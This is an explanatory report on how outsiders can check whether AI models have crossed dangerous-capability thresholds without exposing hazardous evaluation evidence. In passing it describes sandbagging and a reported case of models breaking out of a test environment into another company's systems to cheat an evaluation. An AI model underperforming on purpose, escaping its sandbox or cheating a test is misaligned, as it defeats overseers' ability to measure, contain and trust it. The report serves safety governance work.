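# Checking Dangerous-Capability Triggers Without Publishing the Dangerous Evidence

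## What a capability trigger is and what checking it involves

A capability trigger is a rule that requires a specified action once an AI model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. The action might be halting training, tightening security around the model's files, or reporting to a government. The threshold is the level of ability at which a model meets the trigger. A checker is anyone outside the developer who needs to know whether a model has reached the threshold, such as a rival firm, a government, or the public. Checking is difficult because an attacker can use the evidence needed to tell whether a model has reached the threshold to learn what the model can do, how to get it to do it, or what the test contains.

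The evidence comes mostly from dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. In some of these the model works through a set of tasks alone. In others people attempt the task, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure uplift: how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not chances. If one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with the model.)

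Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Meta had made no such effort for CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. Google's Project Naptime team used basic techniques to raise the score on one class of problem in it from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

### Who makes such commitments

Developers set capability triggers in their safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models grow more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to add safeguards as models reach specified capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. The developer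 writes the rule, runs the test and announces the result. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complains in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that the companies are grading their own work.

Other triggers have so far only been proposed, for agreements among firms or for laws. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a common measure of progress. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him as wanting developers to commit to agreed capability thresholds and not to cross them until new monitoring and safety mechanisms are in place. Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for a law. According to the summary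 in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, one principle would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and a qualified government agency would set the thresholds.

Neither man gave a numerical threshold. Reuters noted that Pachocki also did not say what milestone would lift his limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, as relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

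Who verifies a trigger matters more now that much of the relevant evidence concerns models that nobody outside the developer can buy or try. On 24 November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her that the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some colleagues wanted to keep future models for internal use only. These are second-hand accounts of tests that readers cannot inspect. On the record, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. If the sources are right,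 the models most likely to meet a trigger are ones that a rival or a government cannot rent and test. Anthropic is a partial exception, since Amodei writes that outside evaluators with employee-like access have begun work there.

### An invented trigger

Suppose three rival developers, A, B and C, each promise to stop scaling up any model that solves at least 60 of 100 secret tasks. Scaling up means using more computing power to train the model or a larger successor. The 100 tasks are the dangerous-capability evaluation, 60 is the threshold, and stopping is the action a developer must take when its model reaches that threshold.

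Every party to this bargain has a reason to doubt the others. If A's model solves 63 tasks and A stops, A gives up its lead, and it gains nothing in return if B has a model that solves 70 and doesn't disclose it. A government that wants the promise kept has the same reason to doubt all three. So when A announces that its newest model solved 52 tasks, B would like to see the tasks, the answers and the model. A will refuse, and it may have good reasons.

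### Three reasons to withhold the evidence

One reason to keep the evidence secret is that it could be misused. A transcript in which a model works out how to get past an obstacle in making a pathogen gives any reader instructions for doing the same. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

Another is the need to keep the test out of training data. Developers train models on text gathered from the web, so published tasks and answers are liable to end up in the next model's training data. This damages the test, because the model can then recall answers it should have worked out. In the invented case, a harmless model might reach 60 from memory, and a developer whose model reached 60 without having seen the answers could dismiss the result as leakage.

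Laboratories also withhold trade secrets, including training methods, prompts and tools, the timing of the next model, and sometimes the score itself. A company can choose to disclose this information, though. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories usually guard measurements like perplexity closely. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but he published them because he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed the competitive disadvantage.

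Only misuse involves an information hazard, but developers can cite any of the three reasons for withholding a document, and a blacked-out paragraph looks the same whichever applies. The reason matters because it determines who could safely see the material. A vetted government biologist can read a transcript that would help a terrorist. Even trustworthy engineers at B cannot see A's training methods, although a regulator perhaps could. The test tasks can go to anyone who will not train a model on them, but that is hard to promise on behalf of a rival AI company. The secrets also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A developer or testing body can replace a spoiled test by paying experts to write a new one, and a commercial method loses its value as competitors catch up, but a working route to a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. CSIS asks developers to disclose enough about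 methods and limitations for auditing without enabling misuse or the theft of intellectual property. That aim is sensible but does not specify how much disclosure is enough.

### The six things a checker must know

Before B relies on A's figure of 52, it needs to know that A fixed the rule in advance, that the tested model is the one the rule covers, that the test measures the dangerous capability, that A got the model's best performance, that A computed the score as stated, and that A reported the result on time. A can fail on any one of these while telling the truth about the other five.

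A dated text would normally show whether the rule was fixed in advance, provided that it covers the details as well as the headline number. In the invented trigger, "solves" is ambiguous. Suppose A's model always solves 45 of the tasks, never solves 30, and has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of the remaining 25 on any attempt. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 45 + 25 × 0.3, or about 52. If it gets ten attempts per task and needs only one success, its chance of solving each of those 25 rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and its expected score rises to about 69. A could honestly report either score, but only the higher one stops the scale-up. If the rule doesn't specify the number of attempts, A can choose it after seeing the results. The full text also has to cover tools, time limits and marking standards. The marking standards for dangerous tasks need to be kept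 secret because they describe what a correct dangerous answer looks like.

To know that A tested the right model, a checker would ideally compare the tested copy with the one in use. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. This makes them among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Preventing misuse is another reason to keep them secret, since a thief could remove the safeguards. One training run also yields many versions. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests may score 10 on the same tasks where a version without the refusals scores 52, even though both have the same underlying knowledge. Because A's promise covers *any* model, B also needs some assurance that A has no stronger model that it never tested. The natural evidence is a complete record of A's training runs and computing use, but this would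 reveal to rivals where A is putting its effort.

Whether a test measures the danger depends on its tasks. CSIS says an evaluation should state, among other things, the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources that actor already has, and the obstacle the model removes. Without this information, even an accurate score is hard to interpret. The study with the 4.7-fold odds measured how well people wrote a protocol. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage physical work. A trigger worded as "gives novices significant uplift" could be met on the first result but not on the second. One outside analyst, quoted by Transformer, reviewed the biological-risk tests OpenAI had published for o1-preview and could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met the company's own definition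 of high risk. He was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. Showing him harder and more realistic tasks might have settled it, but the case for keeping those tasks secret is the strongest, because of concerns about both misuse and training data.

Elicitation gives the developer the most room for error and bad faith. A's 52 is only a lower bound on what its model can do, because somebody with better prompts or tools might get 65. A checker would want to see the prompts, the tools, any extra training, and transcripts of the failures, to find out whether the model lacked the ability or failed because of broken software. Transcripts might also hint at sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, whether or not it was told to. But a prompt that reliably gets dangerous work out of a model is useful to an attacker, and a tool set that raises scores on all kinds of tasks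 is useful to a competitor. A can cite either risk as a reason to withhold this material, and B has little means of telling whether that is A's real reason.

The usual evidence for a score is the answers, the marking and the computer logs, or preferably a rerun by someone else. Even a harmless measurement can be hard to check this way. OpenAI computed its perplexity figures on a snapshot of its own code that it had held out of training, Hindustan Times reports, so an outsider without that code cannot repeat the calculation. When the tasks are dangerous, the answers are hazardous as well as private. A correctly added score can also be misleading. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped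 them cheat on the test. A count of solved tasks does not distinguish answers that a model worked out from answers that it stole. The logs do, but a developer cannot publish the logs of a successful break-in.

The remaining problem is timing. If A's model reaches 60 in March and A reports it in June, A has had three months of scaling that the promise was supposed to prevent, while B held back without getting the same restraint in return. Dated test records and training logs would show the delay, but they would also reveal A's development schedule. Such delays already happen. According to Transformer, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on its safety tests, and OpenAI published no safety report at all for GPT-4.1. A developer may have a better reason for delay than commercial interest, since news that a model can break into some widely used system reaches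 attackers as fast as it reaches the people who must repair it. Wildeford draws the opposite conclusion from the same concern. He wants companies to disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that the public has more time to prepare. A private warning to the people doing the repairs would address part of both concerns, but B still wouldn't know whether A had stopped.

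## What each part of an evaluation gives away

A's evaluation report contains most of what B needs to know. Only some of its contents would help an attacker much, so a developer that keeps the whole report secret hides more than it needs to. To decide what it can release, A has to work out who could use each part, and for what.

### Kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways in which true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or compare them with the benefits of knowledge. The catalogue can therefore help a developer spot a hazard on a page, but it is not enough to decide whether to publish that page.

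Several of his categories apply to evaluations. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The general idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a competent team may need nothing more. Demonstrating that something is possible also makes others more likely to achieve it.

An attention hazard arises from pointing people to an idea or target, even one that is already public. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the ones that suit him, and anyone who singles out the most promising does part of that search for him. "It's all on the internet anyway" is therefore an incomplete defence of publishing. Secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller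 after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He also sorts hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who wishes us harm, while a competitiveness hazard helps a rival who may wish us no harm. Losing trade secrets is a special case of a competitiveness hazard. A commitment hazard is the risk that learning something will weaken a party's ability to commit credibly. If B learns that A's model already solves 70 tasks, B's promise to stop at 60 becomes harder to believe and perhaps harder to keep.

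### The report, part by part

| Part of the report | What an attacker could do with it | What a rival developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might cause which harm, and how) | Choose among routes that experts take seriously | Write a similar test |
| Tasks | See which steps experts consider difficult | Train a model on them and spoil the test |
| Answers and marking guide | Follow the solutions | Train on them, with a larger effect on the score |
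| Elicitation method | Get more dangerous work out of the same model or a similar one | Improve its own products |
| Transcripts | Follow worked solutions, including recoveries from mistakes | Train a model to imitate the reasoning |
| Weaknesses found | Get past the safeguards | Look for the same flaws in its own models, or exploit them |
| Score | Judge whether the model is worth misusing or stealing | Judge how far ahead or behind it is |
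| The fact that a model crossed the threshold | Conclude that AI can now help with this kind of harm | Conclude the same, and hurry |

An attacker needs access to a model to use an elicitation method or a weakness in its safeguards, but answers and transcripts are useful even to someone without access. A weakness also loses most of its value once the developer fixes it, while a correct answer stays useful whatever the developer does.

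If A announces only a total score, such as 52 out of 100, an attacker learns roughly how strong the model is but nothing about how to do the tasks. Breaking the total down by subject is more hazardous, because scores of 19 out of 20 in one subject and 2 out of 20 in another would show an attacker which subject to start with.

### Three tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has tried to sort this material, so far only for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), based on expert discussions, sets out what to publish, what to share within trusted networks, and what to keep private. As a precaution, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it that widely will not create an information or attention hazard.

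The public tier should include the research question, the scientific domain, an outline of the methods, the methods and results of any public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run), a profile of any human participants, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. A report on a benchmark should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

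The middle tier is for government agencies, trusted researchers, vendors, outside facilitators and other AI developers. They may see fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and "model enhancements", the brief's term for elicitation techniques. So B could in principle qualify to see much of A's evidence. But the brief deals mainly with misuse, and A would still have commercial objections to showing B its methods.

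The private tier covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. Only the developer, the evaluator and other parties who need this information for a decision, such as a national security agency, should have it. Details of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time.

Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk, meaning that the right tier may depend on the result. In the public tier, these are the models tested, the example tasks, the analysis and the main findings. The others are specific weaknesses and everything in the middle tier except detailed methods. According to the footnotes, a developer may also want to blur the exact field of biology or the participants' profile, depending on what it found. This makes it hard for A to promise B which documents it will release, because the asterisks let A decide after seeing the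 result.

The brief also records a disagreement over elicitation. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their techniques, since readers can't interpret a score without them, but too few agreed for the brief to put the techniques in its public tier. As a compromise, a developer might publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. That would give B only a little reassurance. The Project Naptime team greatly changed a score with only basic techniques, so the number of hours is a poor guide to whether testers tried the right techniques.

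### Less evidence when the trigger is met

Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks some ability (an "inability" claim). They argue that outsiders need the evidence to review the claim, and that evidence from a model that can't do the dangerous thing is less likely to help anyone else do it. But when a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful material private and publish little beyond an overall risk level.

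Under this approach, A would publish a lot about a score of 52 and almost nothing about a score of 63. Public evidence about a capability trigger therefore tends to be scarcest when the trigger is met.

Openness about inability claims gives B evidence where it has most reason to doubt A. A claim that the trigger has not been met lets A carry on, so this is where A is most tempted to lie. Announcing that its model solved 63 tasks would oblige A to stop, and a developer will seldom invent a result that does that.

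The argument that evidence of inability is harmless works for a model that solves 3 out of 100 dangerous tasks. It fails for a model that solves 58 and is still below the threshold, because A then has 58 worked solutions in its files. The closer a score is to the threshold, the more B needs the transcripts and the more hazardous they are. After A admits that its model has crossed the threshold, B and C must still decide whether their own models are likely to be close behind, a government must decide how urgently to act, and somebody must eventually decide when A may resume. Publishing only a risk level helps with none of these decisions. It may also reveal more than A hopes, because readers who are used to full reports will notice when one is missing.

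### The case for publishing more

Some AI safety researchers would publish much more than the tiers allow, including tasks, results, accounts of where models fail, and even small improvements in technique found during testing. They accept that this may attract investment and speed up AI development, but they think underestimating models is more dangerous. A developer decides how well to guard its weights by estimating what a thief could do with them, so it will underprotect a model it underestimates. Even a careful developer can underestimate its model, for example by assuming that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments, too, respond largely to evidence of what models can do.

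These researchers also doubt that publication speeds up progress much. Engineers who work with models daily already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform people outside the field. Companies are already investing so heavily that one more impressive result changes little, and early investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come in a rush later. Hiding a technique may not delay it for long either. Within about two months of the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, several people independently discovered that they could have a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

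Their argument is mainly about the pace of AI development and the risk of humans losing control of it. It applies less to someone who wants to make a pathogen, and the tiers exist largely because of such people. If a model is on public sale, they can question it themselves, so a published score adds little to what they could learn in an afternoon. If the model never leaves the laboratory, the score is useful mainly to someone deciding whether to steal it. But in either case, answers and transcripts could save someone trying to make a pathogen months of work.

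Withholding evidence hurts defenders. A vaccine maker or software maintainer who hears only that a model is "high risk" doesn't know what to prepare for. Governments may receive more through private channels, but independent scientists outside the trusted network can't check whether a test measures the right thing. Almost any announcement still reveals to rivals that a certain level of ability is within reach, and A can't undo that disclosure.

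The case for openness is strong for scores, outlines of methods and limitations, and weak for answers, transcripts and unrepaired weaknesses. Elicitation methods are harder to decide on, because they are hazardous but B needs them to interpret the score.

### How much openness an agreement can bear

States that wanted to limit their weapons have faced a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom agree to arm less, despite the great expense of arming, because inspectors see more than whether a state is cheating. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the rarity, since a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could gain by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned.

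In their model one state can arm in secret and the other watches. They assume that inspection itself costs nothing, that it sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm, and that more of it never weakens the watcher in a conflict. Let τ be the probability, in each period, that the watcher detects secret arming. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both

τ ≥ τ_min (transparency)

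τ ≤ τ_max (security)

If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no such level exists.

The minimum depends on the temptation to cheat. In the running example, A is the side that might cheat, by secretly scaling up a model that has reached 60, and B is the watcher. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret scaling gives A a decisive lead, k its cost to A, and G the value of that lead compared with what A gets if B catches and punishes it. Let S be the most that B can afford to offer as a reward for compliance. If one ignores the discount that both sides put on later payoffs, A will comply when

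[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The bracket on the left is the chance that A loses its reward, either because its success becomes obvious or because it has not yet succeeded and B detects the attempt. The right-hand side is what A expects to gain by cheating. With invented values of λ = 0.2, k = 0.4, G = 10 and S = 4, A complies if τ is at least 0.25. If the lead is worth twice as much (G = 20), the minimum τ rises to 0.875.

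The maximum comes from a different sum. Let X(τ) be what B could get by breaking the agreement and exploiting everything it has seen, Y what A could get by shutting B out and scaling openly, and V the total value of the agreement to both. The agreement holds only if

X(τ) + Y ≤ V

Otherwise, no division of V leaves both sides better off inside the agreement than outside it. X(τ) rises as A reveals more, and τ_max is the point at which the sum starts to exceed V.

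Suppose that τ_max is 0.6. If A publishes only its score, B might have a 10 per cent chance of detecting secret scaling in any quarter, which is too low even when G is 10. If A also released dated training logs and let an outsider rerun the test, the chance might rise to 40 per cent, and both conditions would hold. Giving B the tasks, tools, transcripts and weights might raise it to 90 per cent, but B could then copy A's work. When G is 20, A must reveal enough to give B at least an 87.5 per cent chance, and no level of openness meets both conditions. τ_max falls too, because a more valuable lead also makes open scaling more attractive to A.

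The three developers watch one another, but in the basic model only one side can arm. Coe and Vaynman let both sides arm in an online appendix and find that the main results hold.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases show what narrows the gap between the two limits. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes and also organised Saddam's personal protection, so inspectors could not examine one function without learning about the other. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Other scholars think Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman follow a historical study that found no evidence for this. A's elicitation tools pose a similar problem, because the files that would show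 B that A had tested its model properly would also show B how to build a better model.

The gap is wider where it is easier to separate what a checker needs to see from what must stay secret. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed inspecting missile sites "anytime, anywhere", but both backed away. They later agreed on narrower inspections, including a factory sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. People who design redactions, outside audits and cryptographic proofs for AI evaluations are looking for a similar way to raise τ while keeping X(τ) low.

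AI differs from Coe and Vaynman's model in two ways that make agreement harder. First, even with A's weights and logs, B might fail to find the prompt that takes a model from 52 to 65, so there may be no level of openness at which B can be sure. Coe and Vaynman assume that the watcher could always detect arming with enough access, and they show that a deal would always be possible if openness carried no military risk. Second, X(τ) covers only what B could do with the evidence. If A and B also let a terrorist learn from it, most of the harm falls on people outside the agreement. The limit that protects A from B may therefore be too loose to protect everyone else, especially if A shows its evidence to the public as well as to B.

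### Whether rivals should know each other's scores

Even a harmless number can change how developers behave. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state receives a random level of capability, *x*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is *x* − *s*, so more safety means lower performance. The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. If it succeeds, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 minus the states' "enmity", which measures how bad it is to lose. If there is a disaster, both payoffs are 0.

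The state with better performance is more likely to win the race, but not certain to. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning, which hardly justifies taking a risk. With *m* = 20, the same lead gives an 88 per cent chance.

Knowing a rival's capability can then either lower or raise the risk of disaster. States have less reason to compete if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but may cut safety to gain a small edge if they discover that they are close. If even the slightest lead guarantees a win, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, and one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

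Emery-Xu and colleagues compare making every state's capability public with letting each state know only its own. For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States are safer still if they don't know even their own capability, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. In a plain-language summary, they conclude that revealing capabilities poses no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

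Two Cold War cases illustrate the results. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was behind in long-range missiles and built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate public figures might have prevented part of the build-up. But when the Soviet Union, only slightly ahead in satellites, publicly demonstrated its lead with *Sputnik*, the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but we can't use them to set a value of *m* for AI. If more computing power reliably produces a better model, a small lead may be worth a lot and *m* may be high. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, *m* is lower and the case for publishing scores is stronger.

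Among the three developers, A's announcement that its model solves 52 tasks could calm B if B's model solves 20 and alarm B if it solves 50. But neither state in the race model can promise to stop, and the paper leaves agreements to future work. An enforceable trigger would change B's reasoning, because a rival at 58 tasks would be about to stop. If B can't check whether A will stop, it has good reason to speed up.

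## Publishing totals, risk levels and proxy tests

Aggregate disclosure means publishing totals, risk levels or verdicts instead of tasks, answers and transcripts. It takes a developer almost no extra work, because the figures already exist, and it reveals little that an attacker could use. But anyone relying on the figures has to trust the developer for nearly everything behind them.

### Four levels of detail

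Suppose the 100 secret tasks are split into five tests of 20, and A's model solves 17, 14, 11, 8 and 2 tasks on the five tests. A could publish the five scores, the total of 52, a band such as "medium" (40 to 59), or only the verdict that the model has not met the trigger.

| What A publishes | What B can check | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Five test scores | That they add up to 52, that 52 is below 60, and whether any score looks odd | Which subject the model is best at |
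| Total | That 52 is below 60 | Roughly how strong the model is |
| Band | That the band lies below 60, if A fixed its edges in advance | That the score is somewhere from 40 to 59 |
| Verdict | Nothing, because A has applied the rule itself | That the score is below 60 |

Even the five scores leave most of B's six questions open. B can't tell from a figure whether A fixed the rule in advance or tested the right model. The date on an announcement shows when A announced the score, not when the model reached it. B can check that the scores add up to the total, but not that A marked the answers correctly. Only the separate scores help at all with the two hardest questions, which are whether the test measures the danger and whether A got the model's best performance. If a model solves 17 of 20 tasks in one subject and 2 of 20 in a neighbouring one, B can ask whether a tool broke or the model was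 sandbagging, but B couldn't see that gap from a total of 52.

Any of the four puts A on record. If a leak or an inspection later reveals a score of 63, a published "52" will be much harder for A to explain than a published "medium".

### The part that chance plays

A total of 52 looks exact, but the same model might solve 48 or 57 tasks if A ran the test again. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of solving each task, and its result on one task has no effect on the others. Its chance of reaching the threshold is then

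P(X ≥ 60) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 60 to 100

A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent reaches 60 in 18.3 per cent of tests. One with a true rate of 65 per cent reaches it in 87.5 per cent. So the trigger stops the weaker model nearly one time in five, although it should be allowed to continue, and misses the stronger one time in eight. A could lower the stopping score to 54, which would catch the stronger model 99 per cent of the time, but would also stop the weaker one 62 per cent of the time. (These figures overstate the noise for a model that always solves some tasks and never solves others.)

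A can also use chance to cheat without falsifying anything. If A runs the test five times on the stronger model and publishes only the lowest total, there is a 49 per cent chance that this total will be below 60. If the rule instead counts all five runs together, with a threshold of 300 out of 500, it misses the stronger model about 1 per cent of the time and wrongly stops the weaker one about as rarely. A published total is therefore much stronger evidence when A must also disclose how many runs it made.

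Publishing only a band hides more than it seems to. Suppose B thinks A's model is equally likely to have a true rate of 55 or 65 per cent. If A publishes a score of 52, B should put the chance of the higher rate at about 3 per cent. If A publishes 59, B should put it at about 39 per cent. But if A publishes only "medium", B should put it at about 13 per cent in both cases, which is too worried about a model that scored 52 and not worried enough about one that scored 59. A's model could also climb from 41 to 59 over a year without changing the published band. This vagueness may have some benefit, since rivals who discover that they are close can respond by cutting safety. But B learns equally little whether A chose a band for that reason or to hide how close it was.

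### Scores across versions

A series of totals can reveal more about method than a single total, which reveals little. Suppose A publishes totals of 31, 33 and 52 for three versions of a model, and its release notes mention new training data for the second and long practice with software tools for the third. If the scores are as noisy as in the calculation above, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7. The gain of 2 is well within that noise, but the gain of 19 is very unlikely to be luck. A competitor, or somebody who wants to improve a freely available model, can conclude that practice with tools raised the dangerous ability. If A published separate test scores, they could also see which tests the model had improved on.

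Developers do publish comparisons of this kind. In its summary of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model beat two larger ones at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one biology test. The model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. This gives an attacker no instructions, but it does reveal that a cheap model has a particular strength.

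A could round its scores, or test only after several changes, so that nobody can match a gain to the change that caused it. Either would also make it harder for B to see how fast A is approaching 60.

### When no report comes

Suppose A publishes a verdict whenever its model has not met the trigger, and publishes nothing when it has. Anyone who knows about this habit can read a missing report as an admission. The inference is weaker if A sometimes fails to publish for innocent reasons. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone hears anything, that the model has met the trigger, and *s* the chance that A publishes nothing even though it hasn't. Then

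P(met | no report) = q / (q + (1 − q)s)

If *q* is 20 per cent, the probability of bad news given a missing report is 100 per cent when *s* is 0, 50 per cent when *s* is 25 per cent, and one in three when *s* is 50 per cent. A missing report gives no information only when *s* is 100 per cent, so A can keep its secret only by also withholding good news.

Few developers will want to do that. If B's model solves 58 tasks and B publishes nothing, its rivals and its government may assume the worst, so B would rather publish its total. Every developer below the threshold has the same reason to publish, so those that don't will mostly be above it. An attacker can infer this as easily as a government can, and can use it to choose which laboratory to steal from.

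The obvious remedy is for each developer to publish on the same day every quarter, under the same headings and at about the same length, whatever the result. Nobody could then infer anything from a report's timing or format. A late or missing report could count as a met trigger under the rule, so A would gain nothing by delaying or withholding it.

This solves the problem of silence, but if the quarterly report contains the verdict, attackers can read it too, and if it doesn't, B needs a private channel. A schedule also delays the news. If a model is equally likely to reach 60 on any day of a 13-week quarter, B finds out six and a half weeks late on average and 13 weeks late at worst. Monthly reports would cut the average delay to about two weeks, but they would cost more and give competitors a more detailed record of A's progress.

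A duty to report a met trigger within, say, three days removes most of the delay. B would then take A's silence between scheduled reports to mean that the trigger has not been met, and A would be breaking the agreement by staying silent about a met trigger. But B would need some other source of evidence to detect this, because the schedule provides none.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

A developer can give notice that a model may have reached a dangerous capability level before it knows whether the model has, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, gave the first warning. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown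 to the people who could fix them) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI gave no scores in that notice. It referred to internal evaluations and expert assessments, and listed precautions, including a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model to reach Critical.

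This time OpenAI described some evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. It reported that Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test Astra also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

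An outsider could check some of this. OpenAI worded its definition of Critical almost identically on 7 August and 1 September, so it did not change the threshold while it was deciding. ExploitBench is public, and anyone with the skill could build a similar test from recently disclosed flaws. Running Astra on either test is harder, because OpenAI's results reflect the model under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders wider access, and the company planned to admit only a small group of testers to advanced cybersecurity work at first.

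Outsiders have to take the rest of the evidence on trust, and it bears most directly on the definition. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, while the first condition for Critical concerns unknown flaws in many systems. The evidence in the announcement for unknown flaws was one browser, one operating system and the two zero-days. OpenAI was reporting both zero-days to the software's maintainers, and a published fix would confirm that the flaws existed, but not that Astra found them unaided. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes a research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, telling reporters that Astra could do this "across many well-protected systems". That may well be true, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many systems it had tried.

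We have less reason than usual to suspect exaggeration, because the "Critical" designation obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and restrict what it could sell. But two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and some customers will take "Critical" as a recommendation.

The early notice gave governments and rivals 25 days' warning without revealing any attack method. For the invented trigger, A could similarly announce "cannot rule out 60" as soon as a quick test came close, and pause until it finished the full test.

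### Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic sorts its models by two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2.

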